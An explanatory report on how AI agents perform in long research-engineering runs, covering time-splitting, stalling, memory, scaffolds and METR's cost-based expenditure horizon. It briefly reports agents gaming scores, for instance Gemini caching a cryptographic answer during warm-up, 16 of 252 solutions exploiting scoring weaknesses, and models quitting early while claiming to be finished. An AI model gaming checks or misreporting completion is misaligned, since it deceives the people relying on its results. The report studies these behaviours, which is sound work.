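Choosing a run length, as METR did for each model on RE-Bench, involves a trade-off. Splitting a budget of $T$ hours into $k$ runs gives each run only $T/k$ hours. Longer runs usually score higher on average, but more runs give the scorer more results to choose from.

Let $m(t)$ and $s(t)$ be the mean and standard deviation of scores from runs of length $t$. With a normal distribution and a perfect scorer, splitting beats one long run on average if

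$$\kappa_k\,s(T/k)>m(T)-m(T/k)$$

The left side is the gain from picking the best of $k$ runs, and the right side is the drop in average score from making each run shorter.

In the earlier example, 16 half-hour runs average 0.20, and the best is expected to score 0.55, a gain of 0.35 over the average. That is better than a single eight-hour run averaging 0.45, but a long run would do better if the agent could build on its early discoveries well enough to average 0.70. Splitting the time helps less when the scorer is noisy. If the noise is as large as the true spread in scores, the short run picked as best has an expected true score of only 0.45, the same as the weaker long run.

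On pass-or-fail tasks, the benefit of splitting an agent's time into short runs depends on how its chance of success changes as it works. If it has the same chance of succeeding in its eighth hour as in its first, one long run and many short ones do equally well. Splitting is better if agents tend to get stuck, because a new run starts without the earlier mistakes. It is worse if early work makes later success more likely, or if the agent needs most of a short run to get started.

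Tests on simulated robots produced both outcomes. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs to control the robots. They compared one long session with the best of three attempts, each a third as long. On the hardest set of tasks, the long session was two hours and each short attempt was 40 minutes.

GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.6-flash typically had their first success after 21 and 36 minutes, within the 40 minutes of a short attempt. They scored slightly higher with three short attempts than with one two-hour session, by 1.6 and 2.8 points. The other three models typically needed between about an hour and an hour and a half, and they scored 5 to 24 points lower with three short attempts. One of them, Kimi-k3, submitted a program in 68% of its two-hour sessions but in only 10% of its 40-minute attempts, so keeping the best attempt couldn't help it much.

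Cole and colleagues ran a randomized test of splitting the time limit on five of their engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempted each task either once with the full limit or twice with half the limit each time. After two attempts, the researchers kept whichever result did better on the provided cases. They repeated each condition 48 times for each pair of model and task, for a total of 1,440 runs.

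One full-length run scored an average of 5.7 points higher than splitting the time between two runs and choosing one. Halving the time lowered the score by 9.7 points, and choosing between two runs recovered only 4.0 points. Splitting did clearly worse on the model-training, building-design and aircraft-design tasks and about the same on the other two.

A better scorer wouldn't have changed the average result, because even choosing the better run in hindsight left the split condition 3.4 points behind. The formula roughly explains why. For two runs, $\kappa_k$ is about 0.56, so scores would have needed a standard deviation of about 17 points to make up for the lost time. The 6.3-point gain from choosing in hindsight implies a standard deviation of only about 11.

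The researchers' results for other time limits suggest that the best way to divide the time depends on the model. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 22.1% with an eighth of the time limit and 54.6% with all of it. Picking the best of eight short runs would therefore have to add 32.5 points to match one full-length run, but picking the best of eight full-length runs added only 13.7. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 6.6% and 12.4%, a difference of only 5.8 points, and picking the best of eight full-length runs added 11. Assuming its short runs varied as much as its long ones, eight short runs would beat one full-length run if the scorer were perfect and roughly match it if the scorer captured half the gain. The researchers didn't test this, and short runs may well vary less because so many of them score close to zero.

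Evidence from machine-learning competitions suggests that selection plays a larger role. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* compares ways for an agent using the model GLM 5.2 to spend 24 hours on each of 29 MLE-bench competitions. One option was a single session that allowed many submissions, and another was a series of independent runs of up to six hours, each with one submission. In both cases, the final choice depended on the agent's own validation scores.

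| How the agent spent 24 hours | Share of human entries beaten by the chosen submission | Share beaten by the best submission in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| Independent runs | 64.2% | 71.0% |

The best submission from the independent runs was almost exactly as good as the best from a single session, but a different submission often had the highest validation score. This is probably because each independent run split the data for validation in its own way, so scores weren't comparable across runs. Within a single session, the agent could use the same split throughout.

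The researchers tried to fix this by starting every independent run from the same simple solution, with a common validation method. In tests with 12 hours per competition, this reduced the average loss due to imperfect selection from 5.4 to 2.0 percentage points. But the result for the best submission in hindsight fell from 68.0% to 63.3%, and the chosen submission did no better. The common starting point may have made the runs easier to compare partly by making them more alike.

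## Why a longer single run helps people more than agents

People begin a research-engineering task with work that doesn't raise their score. They read the instructions, figure out what the code does, set up the machine and run a first experiment to check that everything works. This takes about as long in a two-hour attempt as in a forty-hour one, so people lose a lot of time if they start over repeatedly.

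Suppose getting started takes a person 90 minutes and an agent three minutes. The table shows how much of an eight-hour budget each would have left for improving the solution:

| How the eight hours go | Person's remaining time | Agent's remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| One 8-hour attempt | 6.5 hours | 7.95 hours |
| Four 2-hour attempts | 2 hours (30 minutes each) | 7.8 hours |
| Sixteen 30-minute attempts | None | 7.2 hours |

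Splitting the budget into sixteen attempts costs this agent less than an hour, while the person never gets as far as changing the code.

People are slow at first because they need time to get started, but their scores can keep rising for days because they also learn about the problem as they work. Someone whose first three experiments ran out of GPU memory knows to look for changes that save memory, so more of their later experiments are worth running. Such knowledge is probably a large part of why the maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' comparison were so much faster than outside contractors, although the maintainers had built it up over much more than a day.

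### Researchers and o1 on the same papers

The best evidence that people keep improving during a long attempt comes from *PaperBench*, in which a person or agent replicates a paper from a 2024 machine-learning conference. They must write all the code from scratch, without looking at the original code. A language model then checks the submission against a detailed list of requirements that the participant never sees. The score is the share of requirements met, weighted by importance.

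OpenAI's researchers recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They chose four of the benchmark's 20 papers and collected three separate attempts at each, matching people to the papers they felt most confident about. During the four weeks, participants usually had the same type of GPU as the agent and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The researchers graded the o1 agent's 36-hour run after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours.

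People overtook o1 after 24 hours, when its score had long since levelled off. One of the four human attempts ended at 24 hours. On the other three papers, people scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

The human score was the best of three attempts on each paper, while the agent's curve appears to show an average over three runs. Part of the 15-point gap therefore probably comes from picking the best person. However, the researchers let only the best attempt on each paper continue after the first week, so any later rise in the human curve is that person's own progress. RE-Bench's 32-hour score can't show individual progress because it pools attempts.

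Tripling o1's time limit from 12 to 36 hours also raised its average score on the full set of 20 papers only slightly, from 24.4% to 26.0%.

### How a long agent run stalls

*PaperBench* interprets the plateau as a failure of strategy, in which o1 could write a lot of code quickly but couldn't work out how to improve it. Later studies describe several ways an agent can get stuck like this.

An agent often settles on an approach before it has any results. According to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers related to long agent tasks, committing to a plan early keeps the work coherent but makes it fragile if something unexpected happens. One study in the survey found that, on well-defined data tasks, agents that planned everything in advance and revised the plan only when necessary did just as well as agents that thought afresh before every step, and used a half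 to a third as many tokens. But research engineering is less predictable, because nobody knows in advance which changes will help.

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) observed an extreme case of early commitment. They gave agents 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Codex, running GPT-5.4, typically settled on one long script within the first hour and then waited for it to finish. The script ran over a hundred experiments, but the agent was active for only about one of the 12 hours and didn't analyse any results along the way.

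An agent that keeps working soon produces more history than its model can read at once. The scaffold then has to delete or summarise older material, and may lose a detail the agent needs later, such as the setting that caused a crash in hour two. Problems can begin before that, because models use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information near the beginning or end. *The Horizon Gap* calls this kind of decline "context rot". An agent that has lost an earlier finding may repeat a failed experiment or undo a fix without realising it.

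The agent's memory can also be wrong. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a difficult calculation on a GPU, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried a strong algorithm once, found it slow and gave up. When the researchers ran a copy of the agent from the same point without its memory, the copy tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the original.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own summary of another run describes how a noisy test misled it. The agent had to choose training examples that would make a small language model better at following instructions. One early selection scored 52% on a 50-question test, compared with 48% for the untrained model. That was a difference of two questions, with a standard error of about seven percentage points. The agent ran six more rounds, each with at least 20 minutes of training, to try to reproduce or beat the 52%. It eventually used the full 541-question test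 and found that training had been making the model worse. Its best selection contained only eight examples and matched the untrained model.

Once an agent finds something that works, it may stop looking for anything very different, which Zhong and colleagues call "exploration collapse". For example, an agent might discover in the first hour that a different activation function (one of the simple mathematical functions inside a neural network) helps, then spend the rest of the run adjusting learning rates and random seeds with that function in place. Agents also misjudged how original their ideas were. Claude Code repeatedly treated a standard way of lowering the learning rate during training as a creative breakthrough.

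These problems can reinforce one another. An early commitment limits what the agent tests, and one bad measurement can then rule out the main alternative. If the details of that measurement later disappear from the agent's history, it has no reason to doubt the conclusion, and small adjustments to the current solution may look like the only sensible option.

Some runs stop before any of this can happen. In *PaperBench*, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently quit early, claiming that it had finished or had hit a problem it couldn't solve. Li and colleagues told newer models to use their full time budgets of 2 to 12 hours, but Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged only 66 and 70 minutes per task.

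### Early and late progress across 756 runs

Li and colleagues compared seven models and tracked how the agents' solutions changed during each run. All seven models used the same scaffold, Claude Code, and saved a version of their work after each round of changes. Of the 36 tasks, 15 involved making software faster or more efficient, 10 were puzzles and similar challenges, 7 involved developing models, and 4 required fast GPU code. Each task began with a working but deliberately weak solution, and a program scored the results from 0 to 1.

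Average scores ranged from 0.739 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.502 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a gap of 0.237. When the researchers kept only the best of three runs, the gap shrank to 0.122, because DeepSeek gained 0.166 and Opus only 0.051. Part of DeepSeek's larger gain may come from the scoring scale rather than from its inconsistency, since a model that already scores close to 1 on many tasks has little room to gain from repetition.

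To separate early from late progress, the researchers compared the first version that an agent submitted for scoring with the best version in the same run. If these score $x_1$ and $p$, the two measures are

$$\text{early capture}=\frac{x_1}{p},\qquad \text{later headroom capture}=\frac{p-x_1}{1-x_1}$$

Early capture is the agent's first-round score as a share of its best score. Later headroom capture is the share of the gap between its first-round score and a perfect score that it closed afterwards. An agent that starts at 0.4 and peaks at 0.7 has an early capture of 57% and a later headroom capture of 50%.

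| Model | Early capture | Later headroom capture | Scored rounds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.4% | 53.0% | 11.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.3% | 50.8% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 46.9% | 10.1 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 52.5% | 34.1% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.0% | 33.1% | 4.9 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 58.4% | 28.7% | 5.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 83.7% | 16.5% | 2.5 |

Gemini comes closest to the pattern of a fast start followed by a plateau. It reached most of its final score in the first round and improved little after that. GPT-5.5 started lower but improved much more, and the two models' best versions ended up with similar average scores, 0.667 and 0.680.

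The three models with the most late progress completed at least ten scored rounds on average, while the others completed about five or fewer. Some of the apparent stalling may therefore come from agents stopping too soon. But the stalling could also come first, with agents stopping because they have run out of ideas. The measures count all progress after the first round as late, whether it came ten minutes or ten hours into the run, so they can't show when progress slowed.

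Agents can also lose progress they have already made. DeepSeek's final submissions kept only 80% of its best score on average, while the other models kept at least 93%. A longer run gives such an agent more chances to improve its solution but also to damage it.

Agents may also plateau because they rely on well-known techniques. Of the 252 solutions in the researchers' novelty review, 111 mainly combined several such techniques, 16 exploited weaknesses in the scoring, and three counted as novel. An agent that relies on familiar techniques will progress quickly while it still has some left to try, and much more slowly once it has used them up.

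The three novel solutions came from GLM, Kimi and LongCat rather than from the two models with the highest best-of-three scores. All three solutions used familiar components in an unusual way. To predict the next frame of a video, for instance, Kimi's solution estimated how each part of the image was moving, shifted the current frame accordingly and then corrected the remaining errors.

Three novel solutions out of 252 may be an underestimate. Claude Opus 4.8 first sorted the solutions into categories, and people then checked every solution it had labelled novel. This would catch false positives but not novel solutions that Opus had put in another category. The researchers also didn't review human solutions to the same tasks, so it's unclear how many of those would have counted as novel.

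### What agents learn during a run

If agents learned nothing useful as they worked, erasing their memory halfway through a run would do no harm. Li and colleagues tested this on 32 of the tasks. They took the solution from around the middle of a run and had the agent continue from it, once with its full history and once with only the solution. In the second case, they restarted the agent, deleted its notes and removed all comments from the code. They then compared the next version of the solution produced in each case.

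Six of the seven models scored higher on average with their memory intact, with gains from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi scored 0.013 lower, mainly because a few of its unfinished versions scored zero, but memory helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10.

The individual runs show what the agents had learned. On a sorting task, GPT-5.5 had found that one method scored poorly and moved on, but without its memory it went straight back to that method. On a task to speed up part of a language model, Gemini had the same general plan with and without its memory, but only the version with memory had the carefully tuned code that made the plan work.

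So agents do learn during a run, but the same memory that stops them from repeating mistakes can also preserve a bad conclusion or keep them on a mediocre approach. The test doesn't show whether restarting is better than continuing, because the agent without memory still had the half-finished solution, which an independent attempt would not have. The researchers also compared only the next version, because an agent with more time could rediscover what it had forgotten.

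They then tested whether lessons from one task would help with another. Each model briefly summarised what had worked and failed in its best run on one task, then used the summary on other tasks of the same type. Across 19 tasks, this raised DeepSeek's average score by 0.093. Its summaries emphasised checking the rules, verifying results and undoing bad changes. The number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none.

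Other models drew the wrong lessons. Claude Opus 4.7 had learned to save answers for reuse, and spent six rounds applying this to a task where almost every input was different. Worse, on a task about speeding up a cryptographic calculation, Gemini computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored result during the timed test. This greatly increased its score without making the calculation faster.

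Giving agents a short summary of earlier work raised average scores by 0.035, while giving them all the files from the earlier task lowered scores by 0.007, across the three models tested both ways. Agents may struggle to find the useful parts of a long record, which would also make it harder for them to benefit from a long run.

### From 12 hours to three days

To test what happens when agents have much more time, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex three days on each of two of their scientific tasks, with no human help. To prevent stalling, they also told the agents to come up with ambitious ideas at the start and to stop every hour to consider whether they were running creative experiments or merely adjusting settings.

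One task was to train a neural network that could quickly give a good estimate of the flow of electricity through a grid with 2,000 connection points. A standard solver can do this accurately by repeatedly correcting an initial guess, but it's slow on such a large grid.

Claude made most of its progress in the first 12 hours by trying different network designs. It then spent the remaining 60 hours adjusting learning rates, despite the hourly reminders. It still reduced the error by 88% overall.

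Codex also spent its first 24 hours on network designs and training methods, but then it used the neural network's answer as the initial guess for the standard solver. Because the guess was close, the solver needed at most four corrections instead of the usual 50. The combined method reduced the error by 99.5%, although it took about 16 times as long per case as Claude's network when processing cases in batches.

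An agent may not need three days of accumulated understanding to think of this idea. Codex would have missed it if it had stopped after a day, which seems like a good argument for long runs, but Claude had already found a similar idea in a 12-hour run on an easier version of the task, where the grids were smaller and speed didn't affect the score. If such ideas turn up partly by chance, six 12-hour attempts might be as likely to produce one as a single three-day attempt.

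The other task was to forecast carbon levels, and here the extra time seems to have been useless or worse. The table shows how each agent's error on unseen data compared with that of the published model:

| Agent | 12-hour run | Three-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.3% lower | 8.8% lower |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 17.9% lower | 25% higher |

In its 12-hour run, Claude found a new way to set up the forecasting problem, but neither Claude nor Codex found it again in three days. Claude made only one real improvement in the longer run. Codex made no progress for almost 40 hours, then trained 80 to 100 different models and blended their predictions. The blend reduced the error on its validation data by 37%, but the improvement didn't carry over to unseen data. This comparison is imperfect because the 37% is for the blend, while the paper labels the result on unseen data as coming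 from a single model.

The table has only one run in each cell, so it can't show that longer runs generally do worse. But luck can matter more than a sixfold difference in time, since the 12-hour run that found the right idea did much better than the three-day run that didn't. The study didn't include people, so it's unclear whether human researchers would have made better use of the three days.

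### An agent that kept improving

Agents don't always stall on long runs. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AiScientist that kept making progress after others had slowed down. In one 23-hour run, it had to train a program to detect insulting comments. It completed 74 rounds of experiments and beat its own best result 18 times, raising its score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, from 0.903 to 0.982.

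AiScientist divides the work among several agents. A coordinator decides what to do next and assigns it to a specialist, such as one that writes code or runs experiments. The specialists record their plans, results and failed ideas in shared files. The coordinator sees only short summaries and a list of the files, while a specialist can open any file it needs. This addresses the problem of lost findings, because important details stay on disk after they disappear from an agent's context.

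AiScientist, AIDE and Codex each had 24 hours per competition on MLE-Bench Lite, a smaller version of MLE-bench. AIDE and Codex improved quickly at first, and Codex was especially strong in the first few hours. AiScientist started more slowly, probably because it spent time reading the task and planning, but it kept improving after the other two had largely levelled off and eventually overtook them. This sustained improvement looks more like the progress of the human participants in *PaperBench*.

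AiScientist won medals in 81.8% of competitions and AIDE in 34.8%. Both used the same model, GLM-5, so the difference must come from the scaffold. Codex won medals in 68.2%, but it ran GPT-5.5, so that comparison mixes the effects of the model and the scaffold.

When the researchers removed the shared files from AiScientist, the share of competitions in which it won a medal fell by 31.8 percentage points, and its average score on PaperBench fell by 6.4 points. Without the files, it could still produce valid submissions and win about as many bronze medals, but it won far fewer silver and gold ones. The files therefore seem to help mainly with later improvements rather than with producing a first working solution.

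Simply making an agent do more work was less effective. On PaperBench, Chen and colleagues also tested GLM-5 in IterativeAgent, a simpler scaffold that keeps the model working until time runs out. IterativeAgent cost $54.90 per paper and scored 22.4%, while AiScientist cost $12.20 and scored 33.7%. AiScientist's more successful attempts involved fewer experiments than its less successful ones and used more steps to check results.

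The developers ran these tests on their own system, and another group might get smaller gains. The curves also show the best score so far on the data that each agent used to check its work, so they can never go down, and some of the late improvement could come from lucky results on that data. The medal results are more convincing because they don't depend on the agents' own checks.

### Scaffold or model

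AiScientist's results suggest that much of the stalling in simpler agents comes from the scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* likewise argues that the scaffold, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. But the survey also lists separating the scaffold's effect from the model's as one of the field's most important unsolved measurement problems, and the evidence is mixed.

Li and colleagues' results show that the model matters too. All seven models used Claude Code, yet their later headroom capture ranged from 16.5% to 53.0%. Some models may suit Claude Code better than others, so the researchers also ran three of the seven with different scaffolds. Average scores changed by up to 0.055, but the ranking of the three models stayed the same. This was a fairly weak test, since all the alternatives were general-purpose coding tools, which differ from one another much less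 than AiScientist differs from AIDE.

*PaperBench* shows why there may be no general answer. Its researchers compared a basic scaffold, which let agents stop whenever they wanted, with IterativeAgent, which also told them to work in small steps. The table shows the average scores across all 20 papers:

| Model | Basic scaffold | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

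The new scaffold raised o1's score by 11.2 points and lowered Claude's by 4.9, which put o1 ahead. We therefore can't attribute a fixed share of an agent's performance to its scaffold, because the effect of changing the scaffold depends on the model, and vice versa. Changing the scaffold also helped o1 far more than the extra 24 hours did.

A scaffold can fix some causes of stalling. Forgetting seems relatively easy to address, as AiScientist's shared files show. A scaffold can also prevent an agent from stopping too early or replacing a good solution with a worse one. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a scaffold automatically over four rounds, and one rule it added required agents to restore their best version before finishing. The new scaffold raised average scores by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop it and by 0.06 on similar tasks, but gave no clear benefit on other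 types of tasks.

Getting an agent to come up with a better idea is harder, though a scaffold can sometimes help. The improved scaffold also prompted agents after every five saved versions to consider whether they had stopped making progress and should try a bigger change. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Zhong and colleagues' extra instructions raised Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement in the 12-hour runs from 10.4% to 20.1%. But Claude had the same instructions in the three-day electricity task, including the hourly question about whether it was just adjusting settings, and it still spent 60 hours adjusting learning rates.

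## The crossing point measured in money

Comparing people and agents by the hour leaves out what each hour costs. An agent that stops improving after a few hours can still be worth running if those hours were cheap, and one that improves for days can be poor value if every improvement takes thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. In July 2026, METR proposed comparing people and agents by cost instead, and finding the budget at which people become better value.

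### Labour, tokens and experiments on one scale

Two runs of equal length can cost very different amounts, as with MARS and AIRA-dojo on MLE-bench. Dollar costs put labour, tokens and computing power on one scale, and an AI company has to weigh them when choosing between paying an engineer and running an agent.

METR (2026) argues that the cost of optimizing a piece of code should include experiments as well as human labour or AI tokens. RE-Bench included a version of its curves in dollars, but METR notes that it left out the computing power for experiments. That could be a serious omission, because experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs.

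Measuring in dollars has drawbacks too. If a company halves the price of its model, the crossing point can move even though the agent is no better at the work. Someone also has to choose a wage for the human experts. And a chart of cost against score doesn't show speed, though a lab in a hurry may prefer an agent that costs more than an engineer but finishes sooner.

Converting the result back into hours doesn't help much. At $150 an hour, $3,000 is 20 hours of human labour, but if an agent spent most of its $3,000 on GPUs, those 20 hours don't correspond to any time actually worked.

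### The expenditure horizon and the cost saving

The expenditure horizon is METR's name for the crossing point measured in dollars. Let $s_A(x)$ be the agent's score after spending $x$ dollars and $s_H(x)$ the human score for the same money. METR defines the horizon as

$$\sup\{x\ge 0 : s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}$$

In words, it is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as people.

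Suppose people pay $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and an agent's gain rises quickly before flattening at 1.2%. People reach 1.2% after spending 1.2 × $2,500, so the horizon is $3,000. The horizon is the same whether the agent reaches 1.2% after spending $200 or $2,000. But if the agent needed $5,000 to reach 1.2%, people would overtake it before spending $3,000, at a gain below 1.2%.

So two agents with the same horizon can differ a lot in value. METR also proposes a "cost saving", which is the most that someone could save by using the agent before switching to people. As a formula, it is

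$$\max_{x\ge 0}\{s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))-x\}$$

where $s_H^{-1}$ gives what people would need to spend to reach a given score. The table works this out for one possible agent whose gain flattens at 1.2%:

| Spent on the agent | Agent's gain | Human cost of the same gain | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.8% | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| $1,000 | 1.1% | $2,750 | $1,750 |
| $2,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | $3,000 | $0 |

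Of these stopping points, $1,000 is the best. Between $400 and $1,000, the agent's improvement costs $2,000 per 1%, which is cheaper than using people. Over the next $1,000, it costs $10,000 per 1%, and running the agent all the way to its horizon saves no money.

The two measures are nearly equal if the agent makes all its progress almost at once. An agent that reached 1.2% for $100 would have a cost saving of $2,900 and a horizon of $3,000. METR considers the cost saving a somewhat better guide to economic value, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

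Both measures depend on people eventually overtaking the agent. If the agent is ahead at every budget, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score instead. In the table, a gain of 1.1% costs people 2.75 times as much. The horizon is also unreliable if the two curves are nearly parallel where they meet, because a small error in either score moves the crossing point a long way.

### Two years of human progress on NanoGPT

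To draw the human curve, researchers need to know how much money people spend to make progress. The NanoGPT speedrun is useful because every improvement comes with its code and usually an explanation. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss falls to 3.28. Each record is a new version of the training code that reaches this loss faster than the previous record.

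From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, classified the idea behind each record by depth and origin. Upgrading a software library, for example, counted as shallow. The one clear breakthrough was Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training) that developers later used in much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

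Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a speed-up of about 21-fold. Since speed-ups multiply, the deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. By origin, ideas imported from elsewhere produced a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and inventions 1.6-fold.

These figures understate how much deep thinking the progress required, because they leave out the thinking that went into inventing the imported techniques before the contest began. The supply of techniques to import also seems to have shrunk, since only one of the first 20 records came from a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

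Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human, and METR rated all four as shallow to moderate. The agent Locus, for example, combined two GPU operations so that the program no longer wrote an intermediate result to memory. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) puts the gain at about 0.9%. Another agent, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

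METR points out that four recent human records picked at random would look much the same, so the agents' records don't show that agents only have shallow ideas. The teams also didn't disclose what their agents cost, how many attempts failed or how much the human partners contributed, so the contest's history isn't enough to plot an agent's cost curve.

### Sixteen hours for a 1% gain

For the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on changes that added up to 9.8%, or a little over 14 hours per 1%.

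METR then had Claude Opus 4.6 use the code changes and the discussion around them to estimate the effort behind every record. The model's estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by that factor and got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

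The correction is based on only six records. METR's 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which corresponds to about 11 to 26 hours per 1%, or $1,600 to $3,900. Individual records vary far more. One contributor gained 1.3% in five hours by changing a single line, at under $600 per 1%. Another record took 16 hours and gained 0.3%, or about $8,000 per 1%. The model's estimates for single records were also poor, with one that had taken 40 hours estimated at about seven.

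The estimate is probably too low. METR didn't count about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on thinking and chatting about ideas over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that METR did count. The total also leaves out people who tried but never set a record, and the researchers whose papers inspired some of the changes.

METR left out the contributors' GPU costs as well, although it counted the agents'. This makes little difference, because the two contributors each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for 25 records between them. That is roughly $300 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour. Some of their GPU time was free, but even doubling the $300 wouldn't change the comparison much.

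METR puts the price per 1% at around $200 before about record 19, when contestants were mostly importing known techniques. METR expected the price to rise after that, but it has been steady, even as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR doubts that it would stay steady over a wider range.

### Six agent runs from record 78

METR gave six models one run each, starting from record 78 (March 2026, 85.56 seconds). Each run could cost up to $10,000, including model calls and GPUs.

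The late starting point reduced the risk that models would remember the answers. METR had earlier started some runs from record 12, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" from later records. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none of them could recall any.

Keeping the fastest of hundreds of versions favours lucky measurements, so METR timed every apparent improvement at least 40 more times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so both models had horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

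Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final gain of about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. METR considers this equal to one or two typical human contributions.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He especially liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training data, which it found by timing each step. He rejected a change that stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, because it was too closely fitted to that exact number. Counting only the acceptable gains would limit the horizons to about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5.

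#### How much the human price matters

METR recalculated the two best models' horizons with a lower and a higher human price:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon depends on the human price as well as the agent. A tenfold change in that price changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at $1,000 per 1%, GPT-5.5 comes out ahead. The $14,400 figure also exceeds METR's limit of $10,000 per run, so it seems to be based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have kept its gain without adding to it.

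METR blames its own scaffold for some of the expense, because it gave agents constant access to 32 GPUs and they ran many experiments that they probably didn't need. It argues that a cheaper scaffold wouldn't change the horizons dramatically. That is right if human work costs $2,500 per 1% improvement, because Opus 4.8's horizon would only have risen from $3,300 to $3,750 even if its 1.5% improvement had been free. At $1,000 per 1%, the same free improvement would have raised its horizon from $120 to about $1,500. How much the wasteful experiments matter therefore depends on the human price, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

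The table also makes it possible to work out part of GPT-5.5's cost curve. Where the curves cross, the agent and people have the same gain for the same money. A horizon of $160 at $1,000 per 1% therefore means that GPT-5.5 had gained 0.16% after spending $160:

| Spent on GPT-5.5 | Gain | Human cost at $2,500 per 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $160 | 0.16% | $400 |
| $2,300 | 0.92% | $2,300 |
| $9,400 | 0.94% | $2,350 |

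The last $7,100 bought almost no improvement. But METR ran each model only once, and its error bands cover the noise in timing each solution, not the variation between runs. Cole and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs on other engineering tasks, so even the ranking of the two best models could be luck. METR also didn't try splitting the money across several runs. Ten runs at $1,000 each might have done better than one at $10,000, especially if someone had combined their improvements.

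METR estimates that people put about $250,000 worth of labour into the speedrun up to April 2026, and concludes that agents working alone have had minimal effect on its progress. But the tests didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

### Why a second run doesn't double the gain

Even if $1,000 of agent work beats $1,000 of human work, a lab can't expect to double the gain by running the agent again. Cunningham and Shetty, both of METR, explain why by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks more apples per dollar than a person but can reach only the low branches, while a person can reach every apple on the tree. Once the low branches are bare, running the robot again achieves little.

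In the model, each apple is a possible improvement, and low apples are whatever the agent is able to find. They make up a share $\lambda$ of the total. People and agents search without any plan, so the number of apples they find per dollar falls as fewer remain within reach. If $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are their rates of finding apples, the share still on the tree is

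$$\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}$$

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high apples, which only people can.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds those within reach ten times as fast per dollar as people do. With $r_A=1$ and $r_H=0.1$ per $1,000, the shares picked are:

| Budget | Agent alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
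| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |

With the first $1,000, the agent does twice as well as people. A second $1,000 adds only seven percentage points to the agent's score, because it has already made most of the gains it can. Spending that second $1,000 on people would add nearly eight. The two curves cross at about $3,400, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

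#### When to switch to people

A lab should switch when the next dollar buys as much from people as from the agent. Setting the two rates equal and cancelling the common factor gives

$$\lambda r_Ae^{-r_Ax_A}=r_H\left(\lambda e^{-r_Ax_A}+1-\lambda\right)$$

which, solved for the amount to spend on the agent, is

$$x_A=\frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A-r_H)}{(1-\lambda)r_H}$$

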